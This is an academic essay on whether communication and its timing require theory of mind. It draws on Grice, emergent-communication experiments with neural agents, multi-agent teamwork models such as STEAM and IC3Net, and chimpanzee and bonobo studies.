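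Many philosophers would say that B, with its urns, does not understand A at all. In his 1957 article *Meaning*, Paul Grice distinguished the sense in which spots mean measles from the sense in which a person means something by a remark. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a response in her audience, and intends the audience to respond because it recognises that intention. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene also intends to produce a belief in the detective. But this works only if the detective does not notice the intention, so the person has not told him anything.

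Understanding a speaker in this sense requires inference. For example, a worker at the mouth of an aisle might cross her arms at a driver who has never seen the gesture. The driver notices that the gesture is meant for him, works out that she wants him to stop, assumes that she has a reason, and concludes that something is wrong in the aisle. He gets it right the first time, whereas an urn learner would need many rounds of trial and error. He can also discount the gesture if he knows that she has just arrived and cannot have seen the aisle.

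Inference of this kind can work in a program too. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, Cope and McBurney (2025) consider an onlooker who sees a speaker's messages to a listener and the listener's moves around a grid, but not the location of the listener or its goal. Suppose the listener goes right, right and up after the message "0011". If it is taking the shortest route to its goal, it must have started in one of the two left-hand columns, and the goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns and above the bottom row. The onlooker can narrow down what "0011" means by observing more occasions when the speaker sends it and keeping only the locations that fit them all. The onlooker earns no reward from the exchange, so it cannot learn by reinforcing successes. It relies instead on the assumption that both agents are pursuing a goal sensibly. Attributing goals is useful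 here, although the onlooker never has to consider that either agent might be mistaken.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, counts three levels in Grice's condition that the speaker intends the audience to recognise that the speaker intends a response. Ward concludes that higher-order theory of mind is a precondition for linguistic communication. This would settle the claim about timely communication too easily, because agents that communicate would have a theory of mind by definition. Nobody could then tell that two robots were communicating, and not merely exchanging useful signals, without first finding out whether they had a theory of mind. Bennett made a similar point about the chimpanzees that asked each other for tools.

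Skyrms rejects the sharp division between natural and conventional meaning, and regards conventional meaning as a variety of natural meaning that learning and evolution produce. His framework still allows for Grice's speakers, because the state that the sender observes could be what she wants to communicate, and the receiver's act could be to conclude that she intended it. Signalling games show that two agents can coordinate perfectly without fitting Grice's description of human conversation, but they do not refute that description.

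Another objection to Grice is that young children communicate long before they seem capable of such deeply nested thoughts. Cope and McBurney mention an eye-tracking experiment in which twelve-month-olds recognised that speech could convey information about something unobserved, years before children pass the false-belief test. Two philosophers have proposed less demanding accounts. Richard Moore agrees that a listener must recognise what the speaker wants, but he separates this from the speaker's act of addressing the listener. A child can address somebody by catching their eye, without thinking about what that person will recognise. The listener then needs to notice that the message is meant for her and work out its purpose, which requires understanding goals more than beliefs.

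Dorit Bar-On starts from expressive behaviour, such as a dog's growl. The growl shows the dog's anger, what the anger is directed at and what the dog is ready to do. Another animal can respond appropriately to all this without supposing that the dog intended to communicate anything. Bar-On sees such behaviour as a middle stage between mere signals and speech as Grice describes it.

Even these weaker accounts require more than the urns provide. Moore's listener responds to the speaker's purpose and Bar-On's responds to the other animal's state, whereas B responds only to a tone correlated with blocked aisles. If "primitive theory of mind" is to cover receivers, Moore's version is probably the most useful threshold, because it requires the listener to attribute something to the speaker but not to reason about false beliefs.

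### Measuring whether agents listen

It is easy to see what guides a receiver with two urns, but modern agents are usually neural networks whose stored links are spread over many thousands of numbers, so researchers have had to find ways to test whether messages affect them at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished positive signalling from positive listening, and later work adopted these terms. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, and positive listening if a message from another agent changes its behaviour compared with receiving a blank. They found that most measures in use at the time detected only positive signalling.

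In their experiment, two networks played a game in which each chose an action, with payoffs that depended on both choices and changed at random every round. Both networks could see the payoffs, and they exchanged messages before acting. One agent appeared to announce its next move. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own later action, which is zero if the two are unrelated. With two actions per player, it was 0.202. They then trained the networks again, replacing every message with a random one before it reached the other agent. Neither agent could learn anything from the messages it received, yet speaker consistency was still 0.198.

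The apparent announcements were a by-product of the agent's design. The same network layers fed both its choice of action and its choice of message, so the two were related even when the researchers did not train the message part. When they gave the messages a separate network, the figure fell to 0.028. The listener had little reason to use the messages anyway, since it could predict its opponent's move about as well from the payoffs alone.

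Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication to test listening directly. The experimenter holds the situation fixed, substitutes each possible message in turn and records how the probabilities of the receiver's actions change. A message with no effect gives the minimum value. In their games with two actions, the measure was within 2% of that minimum in about 89% of rounds, and in those with eight actions, it was that low in 99.9% of rounds.

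Measuring a message's effect requires holding the situation fixed. Suppose a warning makes B turn left when its errand lies to the west and right when it lies to the east. Over many errands, the warning may not correlate with the direction B turns, even though B attends to it every time. Switching off the radio to see whether performance drops is also unreliable, because a network may fail on any input that differs from its training, even if the missing messages carried no information. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, therefore treat high causal influence as the mark of positive listening.

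But an agent can listen in this sense without responding to meaning. A robot that stopped at every radio signal would pass the test. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version that accounts for how sensitive the listener is to different messages. To find out whether B responds to meaning, the experimenter has to change the message and check whether B's new action fits it. If she changes "aisle three" to "aisle four", B should now avoid aisle four. The urn receiver would also pass a two-tone version of this test, so passing it is not evidence that B models A.

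### Agents that cannot understand themselves

In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to forage on a five-by-five grid. The grid holds two items with different scores, and each agent learns the score of only one. To succeed, both agents must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. They cannot see each other, but each can send one of four messages at every step. Each agent has its own neural network and its own table for interpreting the messages it receives.

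Trained partners succeeded in 98.7% of episodes. When the researchers paired an agent with an exact copy of itself, the success rate fell to 6.5%. The agents had learned to understand their partner's messages but not their own.

In the urn model, each robot has one set of urns for sending and another for receiving. Every successful message from A to B reinforces A's sending urns and B's receiving urns, while successful messages from B to A reinforce the other two sets. Because A's sending and receiving urns are reinforced separately, each direction settles independently on one of the two codes. Half the time the codes are opposites. When they are, the robots still understand each other perfectly, but A would misread every tone from a copy of itself. With more signals and more states to report, two independent codes are even less likely to match.

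People can also hold a conversation in which each speaks one language and understands the other's, as Swedes and Norwegians often do. Unlike the foraging agents, though, a Swede also understands Swedish. The agents cannot have been interpreting a message on the basis of what they would have meant by it, because then a copy of themselves would have been the easiest partner. Interpreting messages that way would be the counterpart of the "empathy" that Premack and Woodruff described.

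The failure shows that near-perfect cooperation within a pair can depend on links that are useless with any other partner. The agents may still have had models of their partners, because an agent with a detailed model of one partner would also misunderstand a stranger who used the same signals differently, at least until it noticed the change.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found two ways to train agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. When training included some self-play, agents succeeded in 96.8% of episodes, both with their partner and with a copy. When three agents, A, B and C, trained in changing pairs without any self-play, they succeeded with a copy in 94.4% of episodes. The second method works because nothing in an agent's input identifies who is speaking. If C has to understand both A and B, it is easier for everyone if A and B use similar messages. A already understands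 B, so once their messages are alike, A also understands its own.

Both remedies changed only the partners the agents trained with. The architecture stayed the same, with no new mechanism for representing a partner. Therefore, whether an agent understands its own messages is poor evidence for or against theory of mind, because pairing an agent with itself tests whether it sends and receives in the same code.

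Experience with one set of partners did not always carry over to others. The researchers arranged fifteen agents in a ring and trained each one only with its two neighbours. When training also included self-play, success declined gradually as the distance between two agents grew, much as dialects change gradually from one place to the next. Without self-play, an agent's messages could resemble those of a more distant agent more closely than those of its own neighbour. This would be expected if each agent has to understand both of its neighbours but never has to talk like them.

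The agents could make some use of a partner that sent no messages. In a harder version of the game, where both items had high scores, agents with messages succeeded 85% of the time. Without messages, they succeeded 40% of the time if they could not see each other and 60% if they could, apparently because they picked up information from their partner's movements. A receiver can thus learn to treat a partner's movements as a cue, much as it learns to treat a tone, whether or not the partner is trying to communicate.

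## How an agent decides when to speak

A receiver can respond well to a warning using only learned links between signals and actions. The sender's task looks harder, because the value of a warning depends on what robot B already knows, where it is going and whether it still has time to turn round. Even so, some of the senders engineers have built work well with very little information about the receiver.

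### Triggers and schedules

The announcer described earlier radios a warning whenever its camera detects a blocked aisle. This trigger depends only on the state of the floor, so robot A needs no information about robot B to decide when to speak.

Suppose A reports what it has seen on a fixed schedule, say every ten minutes, and B reaches the aisle four minutes after the pallet falls. The pallet is equally likely to fall at any point in the ten-minute cycle, so the chance that the next report comes in time is 40%. If A reported every four minutes, B would always hear in time, but A would send fifteen reports an hour even on days when nothing fell.

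Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams*, measured this waste in simulated search-and-rescue missions, where agents look for survivors on a grid and share what they find over a weak radio link. They tuned the schedules to use the channel as little as possible, then compared them with senders that transmit only when a message's value to the team outweighs the resources needed to deliver it. To meet the same mission targets, the schedules used the channel 1.2 to 8.5 times as much as the selective senders did.

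### A duty to tell the team

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, derived some of the messages teammates send from a definition of teamwork. Their example is a convoy of two cars, in which the leader shows the follower the way home. Suppose each driver only intends to play their part for as long as the other does. If the leader realises that she doesn't know where the follower lives, she has to give up the plan, and nothing stops her from speeding away without telling him. Even a considerate leader may drive on when the follower pulls over with engine trouble, because she thinks he now knows the way.

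An agreement to act together must therefore cover the case where one party learns something the other has not. Levesque and colleagues define two agents as having a joint commitment if they mutually believe that they have not yet reached the goal and that both want to reach it. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, each must keep at least a "weak goal". An agent has a weak goal if it still wants the original goal, or if it has privately discovered that the goal is achieved or impossible and wants this to become a mutual belief.

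The duty to speak follows from the definition. If one agent discovers that the goal is impossible, it can no longer pursue the goal, but its weak goal has to last until both agents mutually believe that the goal is impossible. The only weak goal left to it is to bring about that mutual belief, which usually means telling the other agent. The same reasoning applies to success, so a follower who recognises his own street has to signal before he turns off. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by signs and rules, but *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) did not count that as teamwork, and those drivers don't owe each other such a signal.

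A has to tell B about the pallet if the two have jointly committed to bringing a crate through the aisle, but not if B is on its own errand, however useful the warning would be. The theory also leaves the timing open. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that the theory specifies no precise policy for reaching mutual belief, and describes a well-known system by Jennings in which agents report that they have achieved a joint goal as soon as they believe they have.

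Mutual belief involves infinitely nested beliefs about beliefs, and theorists of distributed computing have proved that some kinds of coordinated timing require something like it. But Jennings's rule depends only on what the sender believes about the goal. A robot could follow it without representing its teammate's beliefs, so an agent that communicates when the rule requires may still be responding to a fixed trigger.

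### Weighing the duty against its cost

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* applied the theory to teams of simulated helicopter pilots in a military training program. The pilots had previously followed coordination plans that programmers wrote for each situation, and coordination failed whenever something unforeseen happened. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home without the others.

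Tambe's general model of teamwork, STEAM, requires every pilot to report when a joint task is finished, impossible or irrelevant. But pilots share many small tasks, and reporting the end of each one would overload the radio, so STEAM compares the expected reward from speaking with that from staying silent. The team earns R for ending the task together. Sending a message subtracts c from this reward, and losing coordination subtracts m. If τ is the probability that the teammates do not already know the fact, speaking brings R − c and silence brings R − τm on average. The pilot should therefore speak when τm is greater than c.

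In clear weather, for example, pilots don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because their teammates can probably see it and little goes wrong if they can't. They do report enemy tanks, because although their teammates have probably seen the tanks too, the penalty is high if they haven't. In poor visibility τ rises, and the pilots start to announce waypoints as well.

STEAM estimates τ roughly, as low, medium or high. In doing so, it attributes perception to others, but only by assuming that a pilot's teammates at the same place can see whatever the pilot can see. This assumption would mislead A whenever a row of shelves hid the pallet from B.

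Even so, the method worked when Tambe compared three teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions. The "balanced" team followed the rule, the "cautious" team always reported, and the "reckless" team spoke only when the penalty was high. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. Under normal conditions, the reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message that the others very probably needed, as the penalty was only medium. In a separate transport exercise, the reckless team managed with one or two messages and failed only when Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late, so a routine run can hide a team's poor decisions about when to speak.

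STEAM also allows for doubt about the news. If δ is the probability that the reported event really ends the task and n is the nuisance caused by a false alarm, the pilot should speak when δ × τ × m is greater than c + (1 − δ) × n. If n is high and the pilot is unsure, it can instead send a weaker message that reports a possible threat. This message causes no nuisance but brings less benefit.

### Anticipating what a teammate needs

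A teammate may have no use for a fact it doesn't know. In STEAM, programmers have to specify which information later tasks depend on, so that a pilot who reports tanks also gives their position. *CAST* (Yen, Yin and colleagues, 2001) made teammates' information needs central to its system. Its agents volunteer information to teammates who might need it, without waiting for a question or for a joint goal to fail.

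To do this, the agents need to know the team's plan. Yen and colleagues wrote the team's structure and procedures in a language called MALLET, and used Petri nets to represent each agent's beliefs about progress. A Petri net is a diagram of stages and the steps between them, with markers that move as the work advances. In the warehouse, the plan might assign B the step "drive through aisle three" and list "aisle three is clear" as a condition for it. When A sees the pallet, it can look up which steps depend on that aisle, who performs them and whether the team has already finished them.

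*On modeling and simulating agent teamwork in cast* (Yen, Fan and colleagues, 2003) compares this arrangement to the overlapping mental models that human teams use to anticipate each other's needs. A uses the marker for B's current step as its model of B. But A gets B's goal from a shared plan rather than inferring it from B's behavior, so if B departed from the plan, A would offer help with a step B was no longer taking.

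### Calculating the value of a message

STEAM's τ gives the probability that B does not know about the pallet, and a plan like the one in CAST helps estimate the probability that B will take the aisle. The estimator from the first warehouse example multiplies these probabilities by the loss that a warning would avoid, then subtracts the penalty for sending a message to get the value of speaking. The second probability must assume that B does not know about the pallet, since B would go round if it knew. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, a warning would save B a loss of 10, and the penalty is 1, then the value is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 1 = +2, so A speaks. The table shows what happens if B probably knows already, or if the warning comes so late that it saves only 4.

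| Situation | B does not know | B will take the aisle | Loss avoided | Value if a message costs 1 | Value if messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B may well be unaware | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 | +2 | +3 |
| B probably knows | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| The warning comes late | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, developed a more general version, in which the speaker predicts what its partner will do with and without the message. The value of the message is the expected payoff of the speaker's best action if it sends the message, minus the expected payoff of its best action if it doesn't. If no message has a positive value, the speaker should stay silent.

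In their main example, two robots on a joint mission can make observations from two points, one worth 2 and the other worth 4. The speaker is closer to the poorer point, and its partner is closer to the better one. Each robot incurs a travel penalty of 1 for going to the point nearer to it and 2 for going to the other. The speaker wants to maximise the total value of the observations minus its own travel penalty. It puts the chance that its partner can see the better point at 10%, because trees probably block the view.

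A partner that cannot see the better point will stay where it is, because it would have to give up 2 for an observation worth 2 that the speaker might make anyway. Without a message, the speaker does best by going to the better point itself, for a payoff of 4 − 2 = 2. If the speaker tells its partner about that point, the partner will go there and the speaker can take the other one, for a payoff of 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3. If the message gets through only with probability p, it is worth 3.6p − 0.6, or nothing when p is below 1/6.

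The same method compares possible messages. Announcing "I will observe from point P2", the better point, is worth only 1. The partner is then equally likely to stay where it is or go to the poorer point, so the message adds a 50% chance of an observation worth 2. A remark about the temperature of a distant star is worth zero, even if it is news to the partner. In another example, the speaker wears camouflage, and its partner may mistake it for a bush. Telling the partner "I am not a bush" is worth 0.5, while announcing where the speaker will go is worth 2.

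Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee held that properly assessing a message's effect requires a model of the other agents' mental states. Their speaker has two models, one of a partner that can see the better point and one of a partner that cannot. Both include assumptions about what the partner expects the speaker to do, and this nesting stops where the speaker has no more information. The design is much richer than Tambe's, and it is the clearest case here of an agent timing its messages by reasoning about a partner's mind.

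In the warehouse example, A may need only a rough estimate of whether B knows. If there is a 0.6 chance that B will take the aisle and the loss is 10, A should speak whenever the probability that B does not know is above 1/6. A would still make the right choice if it estimated that probability at 0.2 when the true figure was 0.5, and would need a more precise estimate only if the true figure were close to 1/6.

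The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee considered only the immediate effects of a message, a simplification they called myopic. Suppose A can wait to see whether B turns towards the aisle, and a warning then would still save 9. A would speak only in the 60% of cases where B turns that way, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × (0.5 × 9 − 1) = 2.1, slightly more than the 2 it gets by speaking at once. If the later warning would save only 4, waiting would be worth 0.6 and A should speak immediately. A robot may therefore stay silent because it has judged that B doesn't need the warning, or because it can wait to see whether B will.

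### Free messages and selective silence

If messages are free, every value in the last column of the table is positive. The lowest possible value is zero, when B certainly knows already. The estimator therefore loses nothing by always speaking. The announcer is just as timely even though it estimates nothing, so checking whether B got its warnings in time would not distinguish the two robots.

The difference appears only when speaking carries a penalty. Suppose the first two situations in the table occur equally often. The announcer gains 2 in one and loses 0.4 in the other, an average of 0.8. The estimator also gains 2 in the first, but it avoids the loss in the second by not sending a warning, so it averages 1.

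Messages take up the receiver's attention, and Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee found that a truthful message between cooperating robots can do harm even if sending it uses no resources. In one of their cases, a robot has received a message that its partner thinks probably got lost. The robot expects a payoff of 3 if it does not acknowledge the message. Sending an acknowledgement that has less than an even chance of arriving lowers this payoff, because the robot can no longer tell which plan its partner will follow. Language model agents often send messages of little use. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that more communication did not bring higher rewards, and that most messages told a lead agent about outcomes it would receive anyway.

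### Networks that learn when to open a channel

Programmers supplied the rules and most of the numbers in these systems. In *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) instead had neural networks learn the timing from rewards, using a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. In their system, IC3Net, each agent has an internal state that summarises what it has observed and heard. At every step, a small additional network reads this state and opens or closes the agent's gate. The other agents receive an average of the internal states of all agents whose gates are open.

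They studied the gates in a game where short-sighted predators search a grid for a stationary prey. A predator that has reached the prey earns a reward at every step. This reward is 0.05 times the number of predators at the prey in the cooperative version, and 0.05 divided by that number in the competitive version. If a lone predator at the prey reveals its position and one other predator arrives, the first predator's reward rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in the cooperative version but falls to 0.025 in the competitive one.

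The agents learned to use their gates according to these incentives. Cooperating predators kept theirs open almost all the time. Competing predators spoke rarely, mostly while still searching, and stopped once they reached the prey. The prey also had a gate, and it learned to keep quiet because it earned a reward for every step before a predator found it.

This silence is selective, but it does not require any view of what the others know. A competing predator only has to detect that it has arrived. It is also protecting its own reward, whereas a cooperative robot stays silent because its partner does not need the information. Where agents did cooperate, sending messages carried no penalty, so training did not encourage silence. Singh and colleagues even suggested fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks to speed up training.

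Singh and colleagues fixed the gate in a task where cars that cannot see each other cross a junction. At medium difficulty, IC3Net succeeded in 89.3% of runs, against 54.3% for CommNet, an earlier network that always communicates. Because the gate was fixed, better timing cannot explain this gain, and they credited it to rewarding each agent individually. On the largest predator grid, in a version where the presence of other predators does not affect a predator's reward, IC3Net needed 52.4 steps on average and CommNet 76.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of timing either, because CommNet lacked both the gate and the individual rewards.

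Later researchers have tried to make the choice to speak easier to understand. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a threshold that removes redundant messages and weights the rest by importance. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, kept most of IC3Net but replaced its learned gate with a rule that opens the channel between two agents when their beliefs differ enough. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. If A is 99% sure that the aisle is blocked and B thinks it 50% likely, the divergence is about 0.64. If B thinks it 90% likely, the divergence is about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.5, A would speak only in the first case.

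On a 20-by-20 grid, Kaman's best threshold gave a success rate of 42%, compared with 31% for IC3Net. On a smaller grid, IC3Net did slightly better. The gain on the large grid may partly reflect a weak baseline, since IC3Net took 75.3 steps there in Kaman's runs but 52.4 in the original paper.

Kaman's rule is closer to attributing ignorance than IC3Net's gate is, because it depends on a difference between what two agents believe. But the program reads B's beliefs directly from B's network, one step late, so A does not infer them. A real robot would have them only if B had already transmitted them. The rule also does not depend on whether the difference matters, so A would warn an unaware B even if B were parked at the far end of the building for the night.

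### Choosing recipients by their inferred goals

The agents in *ToM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) do infer something about their partners. In the main task, several cameras turn to keep as many moving targets in view as possible. Each camera uses the positions and directions of the others to estimate which targets each of them can see, and then predicts which ones each will follow. It uses these predictions to decide which cameras to message. The message is the sender's prediction of the receiver's goals, which helps the cameras coordinate which targets each one follows.

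The network still tended to send messages to nearly everyone. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the goals each receiver chose with and without its incoming messages. If the difference was small, they labelled the connections to that receiver as redundant and trained the senders to cut them. This resembles the causal influence measure of Lowe and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues used the result to train the sender. The labels were somewhat crude because each one covered all of a receiver's messages together, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some labels were wrong.

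With four cameras and five targets, ToM2C earned a reward of 75. TarMAC, in which every agent broadcasts, earned 71, and three other methods earned about 66. A search program that could see the whole scene earned 80. ToM2C also used far less bandwidth than the other methods that send messages, even without the step that cut redundant connections. Its messages contained only predicted goals, while the others had to send observations, so much of the saving came from shorter messages rather than better timing.

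Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Removing the network that models partners hurt performance more than removing the messages did, which suggests that the predictions helped agents choose their own targets as well as communicate. The test is somewhat imperfect because the message sender relies on the partner model, so removing the model meant changing the sender too. In training, the system learned to predict its partners by comparing its guesses with their actual observations and goals, which it would not have when deployed.

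ToM2C comes close to the "perception-goal psychology" that Call and Tomasello ascribed to chimpanzees, since it estimates what its partners see and what they are trying to do. It cannot represent that a partner is mistaken, but choosing messages in this task didn't require that.

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, trained senders on how much a message helps, which is a stricter test than whether it changes the receiver's plan. A message's score is the estimated value of the receiver's best action with the message, minus the estimated value of its best action with a blank in the message's place. A message that improves no decision scores zero, however much information it carries. The calculation is close to Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's, with trained networks supplying the estimates. The method mainly shapes what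 agents say and in what order, not when they keep quiet.

The experiments by Rezazadeh and colleagues bear most directly on whether good timing needs a model of the partner's mind. Their sender can use any method of valuing a message. One method, the theory-of-mind value, treats each teammate as a planner that picks its next target based on what the team knows. The sender predicts how a message would change that choice and how much better the new choice would be. Other methods use simpler quantities, such as the age of teammates' information. The theory-of-mind value brought no consistent gain over these simpler methods.

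Rezazadeh and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. An error in a message's estimated value changes the decision only if the true value is close to the threshold, where delivering the message and withholding it are about equally good. Their system usually kept its advantage over schedules even when its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of seven. It could lose that advantage in the search task when the estimates did not depend on what the message was about, so the sender needed some idea of what was useful.

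The result does not show that a sender can do without information about what its teammates know. In these missions, a coordinator combines all the reports it receives and broadcasts the result, so every sender has an up-to-date record of what the whole team has heard, though not of what a teammate has seen but not yet reported. The broadcast supplies most of the information that a sender would otherwise need a partner model to estimate. A robot without such a record would need another way to tell whether its partner already knows something.

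## Detecting that a partner does not know: the evidence from apes

The robots that Rezazadeh and colleagues simulated could use a shared broadcast to tell what their teammates had heard. An animal has no such record, so to inform only the partners that need it, the animal has to detect some difference between those that know and those that don't. Several experiments have tested whether apes can do this. The experiments closely resemble the warehouse example, because the ape can choose not to signal and its partner only sometimes needs the information.

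### Alarm calls about snakes

In *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues placed model vipers on paths that chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest were about to take. Crockford explained in the Max Planck Society's *I know something you don’t know* (2011) that they chose these vipers because they are well camouflaged and stay in one place for weeks, so it is worthwhile for a chimpanzee that finds one to tell the others.

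The researchers watched how 33 chimpanzees reacted to the snake. A chimpanzee was more likely to give alarm calls if the group members with it had not seen the snake or had not been there when others called. The caller's own arousal and the risk to its audience affected how fast it called, but did not significantly explain whether it called at all.

Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, thought fear could still explain the result. When the audience did not know about the snake, the caller had only just discovered it too, so the extra calls might have expressed its own fright. The most important evidence therefore came from callers that already knew about the snake. They called more to group members that had heard alarm calls but not seen the snake than to those that had seen it. But this comparison used only a small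 part of the data, and in every case another chimpanzee was approaching the snake. A chimpanzee that hasn't seen a snake may walk towards it too quickly or confidently, which might itself alarm the caller.

Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017) answered this objection in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes* by replacing the audience with a hidden loudspeaker. They placed it near a path and played a recorded call from a group member that was actually more than 200 metres away. The call was either an "alert hoo", which chimpanzees give when they find a hidden threat, or a similar-sounding "rest hoo", which is unrelated to threats. About 26 seconds later, on average, the chimpanzee on the path came across a model viper. The loudspeaker stayed silent after the call, so the chimpanzee had no further behaviour from the group member to react to.

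The researchers ran 21 trials with ten chimpanzees. After hearing a rest hoo, the chimpanzees gave more alert hoos when they saw the snake. They were also more likely to move to a spot where they could look back and forth between the snake and the loudspeaker, a behaviour the researchers called marking. After hearing an alert hoo, they soon lost interest in the loudspeaker.

Fright could explain the larger number of calls, since a chimpanzee that has heard no warning should be more frightened by the snake. But a more frightened animal should also call faster and look at the snake for longer. The chimpanzees called more slowly after a rest hoo, and the time they spent looking at the snake did not differ significantly. The evidence on speed is limited because it comes only from trials in which they called.

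Crockford and colleagues also reanalysed 37 cases from the earlier experiment, which used real audiences. The chimpanzees marked the snake's position in 14 of them, and never stopped before another chimpanzee had seen it. On average, they marked for 55 seconds before the other animal saw the snake and 15 seconds afterwards. The signals seem to have helped others avoid the snake. When the finder gave none, other chimpanzees passed within a metre of the snake in 6 of 15 cases, but none did so when the finder called or marked.

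These results make fright an unlikely explanation, but they do not rule out a simple rule based on cues. In the playback experiment, a chimpanzee could succeed with the rule "call on seeing a snake, unless an alert hoo has just come from over there". Crockford and colleagues acknowledged that they could not completely exclude learned associations. They considered it more plausible that a chimpanzee sees a group member as being in danger if that member has neither looked at the snake nor called, without considering what the member knows.

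*Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* reports that chimpanzees were less likely to call at a snake if another animal had already called, whereas bonobos were more likely to. A bonobo that joins in is not obviously saving its warnings for those who need them. However, bonobos have provided the strongest evidence so far of communication that depends on what a partner knows.

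### Three bonobos and three cups

Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested whether three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, could represent ignorance. Earlier controlled experiments had not shown that apes can do this. In those experiments, an ape might have to avoid food that a competitor knew about, which it could do by recognising when the competitor knew something, even if it had no concept of ignorance.

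In the new experiment, a bonobo sat across a table from a human partner, with three upside-down cups between them. A second person hid food under one of the cups while the bonobo watched. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

The bonobos first had 48 familiarisation trials, in which the partner saw where the food went. He then uncovered it, immediately or after five seconds, whether or not the bonobo pointed. This taught the bonobos that he would help if he knew where the food was, and it reduced how often they pointed.

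In the test trials, the researchers put a barrier between the partner and the cups while the second person hid the food. In knowledge trials the barrier had a window, and in ignorance trials it was opaque. After the researchers removed it, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups twice and asked aloud where the food was. He did this in both kinds of trial, so the bonobos could not tell from his behaviour at that stage whether he knew. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind, mixed with 72 more familiarisation trials.

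The bonobos pointed more often when the partner was ignorant. The odds of pointing in a knowledge trial were 0.29 times those in an ignorance trial (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.67). For example, a bonobo that pointed in half of the knowledge trials would be expected to point in about 77% of the ignorance trials. The estimate is large but imprecise, as expected with three animals.

The bonobos also pointed sooner when the partner was ignorant (response-time coefficient 1.51, interval 1.13 to 2.02). But Townrow and Krupenye recorded trials without pointing as the maximum response time, so this measure partly reflects how often the bonobos pointed and is not fully separate evidence.

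When the bonobos did point, they chose the right cup more often than chance in both kinds of trial. They might have been reaching for the food rather than communicating, so the researchers also tested Nyota with nobody across the table. He pointed significantly more when an ignorant partner was there than when he was alone at the table. This suggests that he meant his gesture for someone, but the result comes from one bonobo and does not show what he thought his partner knew.

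Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent ignorance "in some form" and use this to communicate. On their interpretation, the bonobo keeps track of where the food is and that the partner doesn't know. They left open whether the bonobo wants to change what the partner knows or only what he does.

The design's main strength is that it leaves few cues. The only relevant social difference between the conditions was whether the partner could watch the second person hide the food. However, the partner knew where the food was whenever the barrier had a window and never when it was opaque. Bonobos following the rule "point if the barrier has no window" would therefore produce the same results, though one would still have to explain how they came to follow it.

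### Pointing without any view of what the partner knows

In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) accepted that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner but doubted that the bonobos represented his ignorance. They asked readers to imagine being chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside a window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but can still see that banging on the window and pointing at the key might help. A bonobo in an ignorance trial might likewise start with no view of what its partner knows, and point because this makes him more likely to choose the right cup.

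The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the bonobo has the same incentive to point under both. Suppose the partner always chooses the cup the bonobo points to. If the bonobo believes he is ignorant, it should expect him to guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. If it has no view of what he knows, it has no reason to expect him to choose one cup over another, so it also gives him a one-in-three chance. Either way, pointing raises the chance of getting the food from 1/3 to 1.

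| What the bonobo attributes to its partner | Expected chance of success without pointing | Increase from pointing |
|---|---|---|
| He knows where the food is | 1 | 0 |
| He does not know | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No view, with every cup equally likely | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No view, but an even chance that he knows | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last row covers a more cautious bonobo, which thinks the partner is as likely to know as not. The partner would certainly succeed if he knew and would have a one in three chance if he guessed, so his expected chance of success is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Pointing is still worthwhile unless it takes a lot of effort. Adding more cups would not help much to separate the first two explanations either. With fifty cups, a bonobo that attributed ignorance and one that considered every cup equally likely would both expect a success rate of 1/50.

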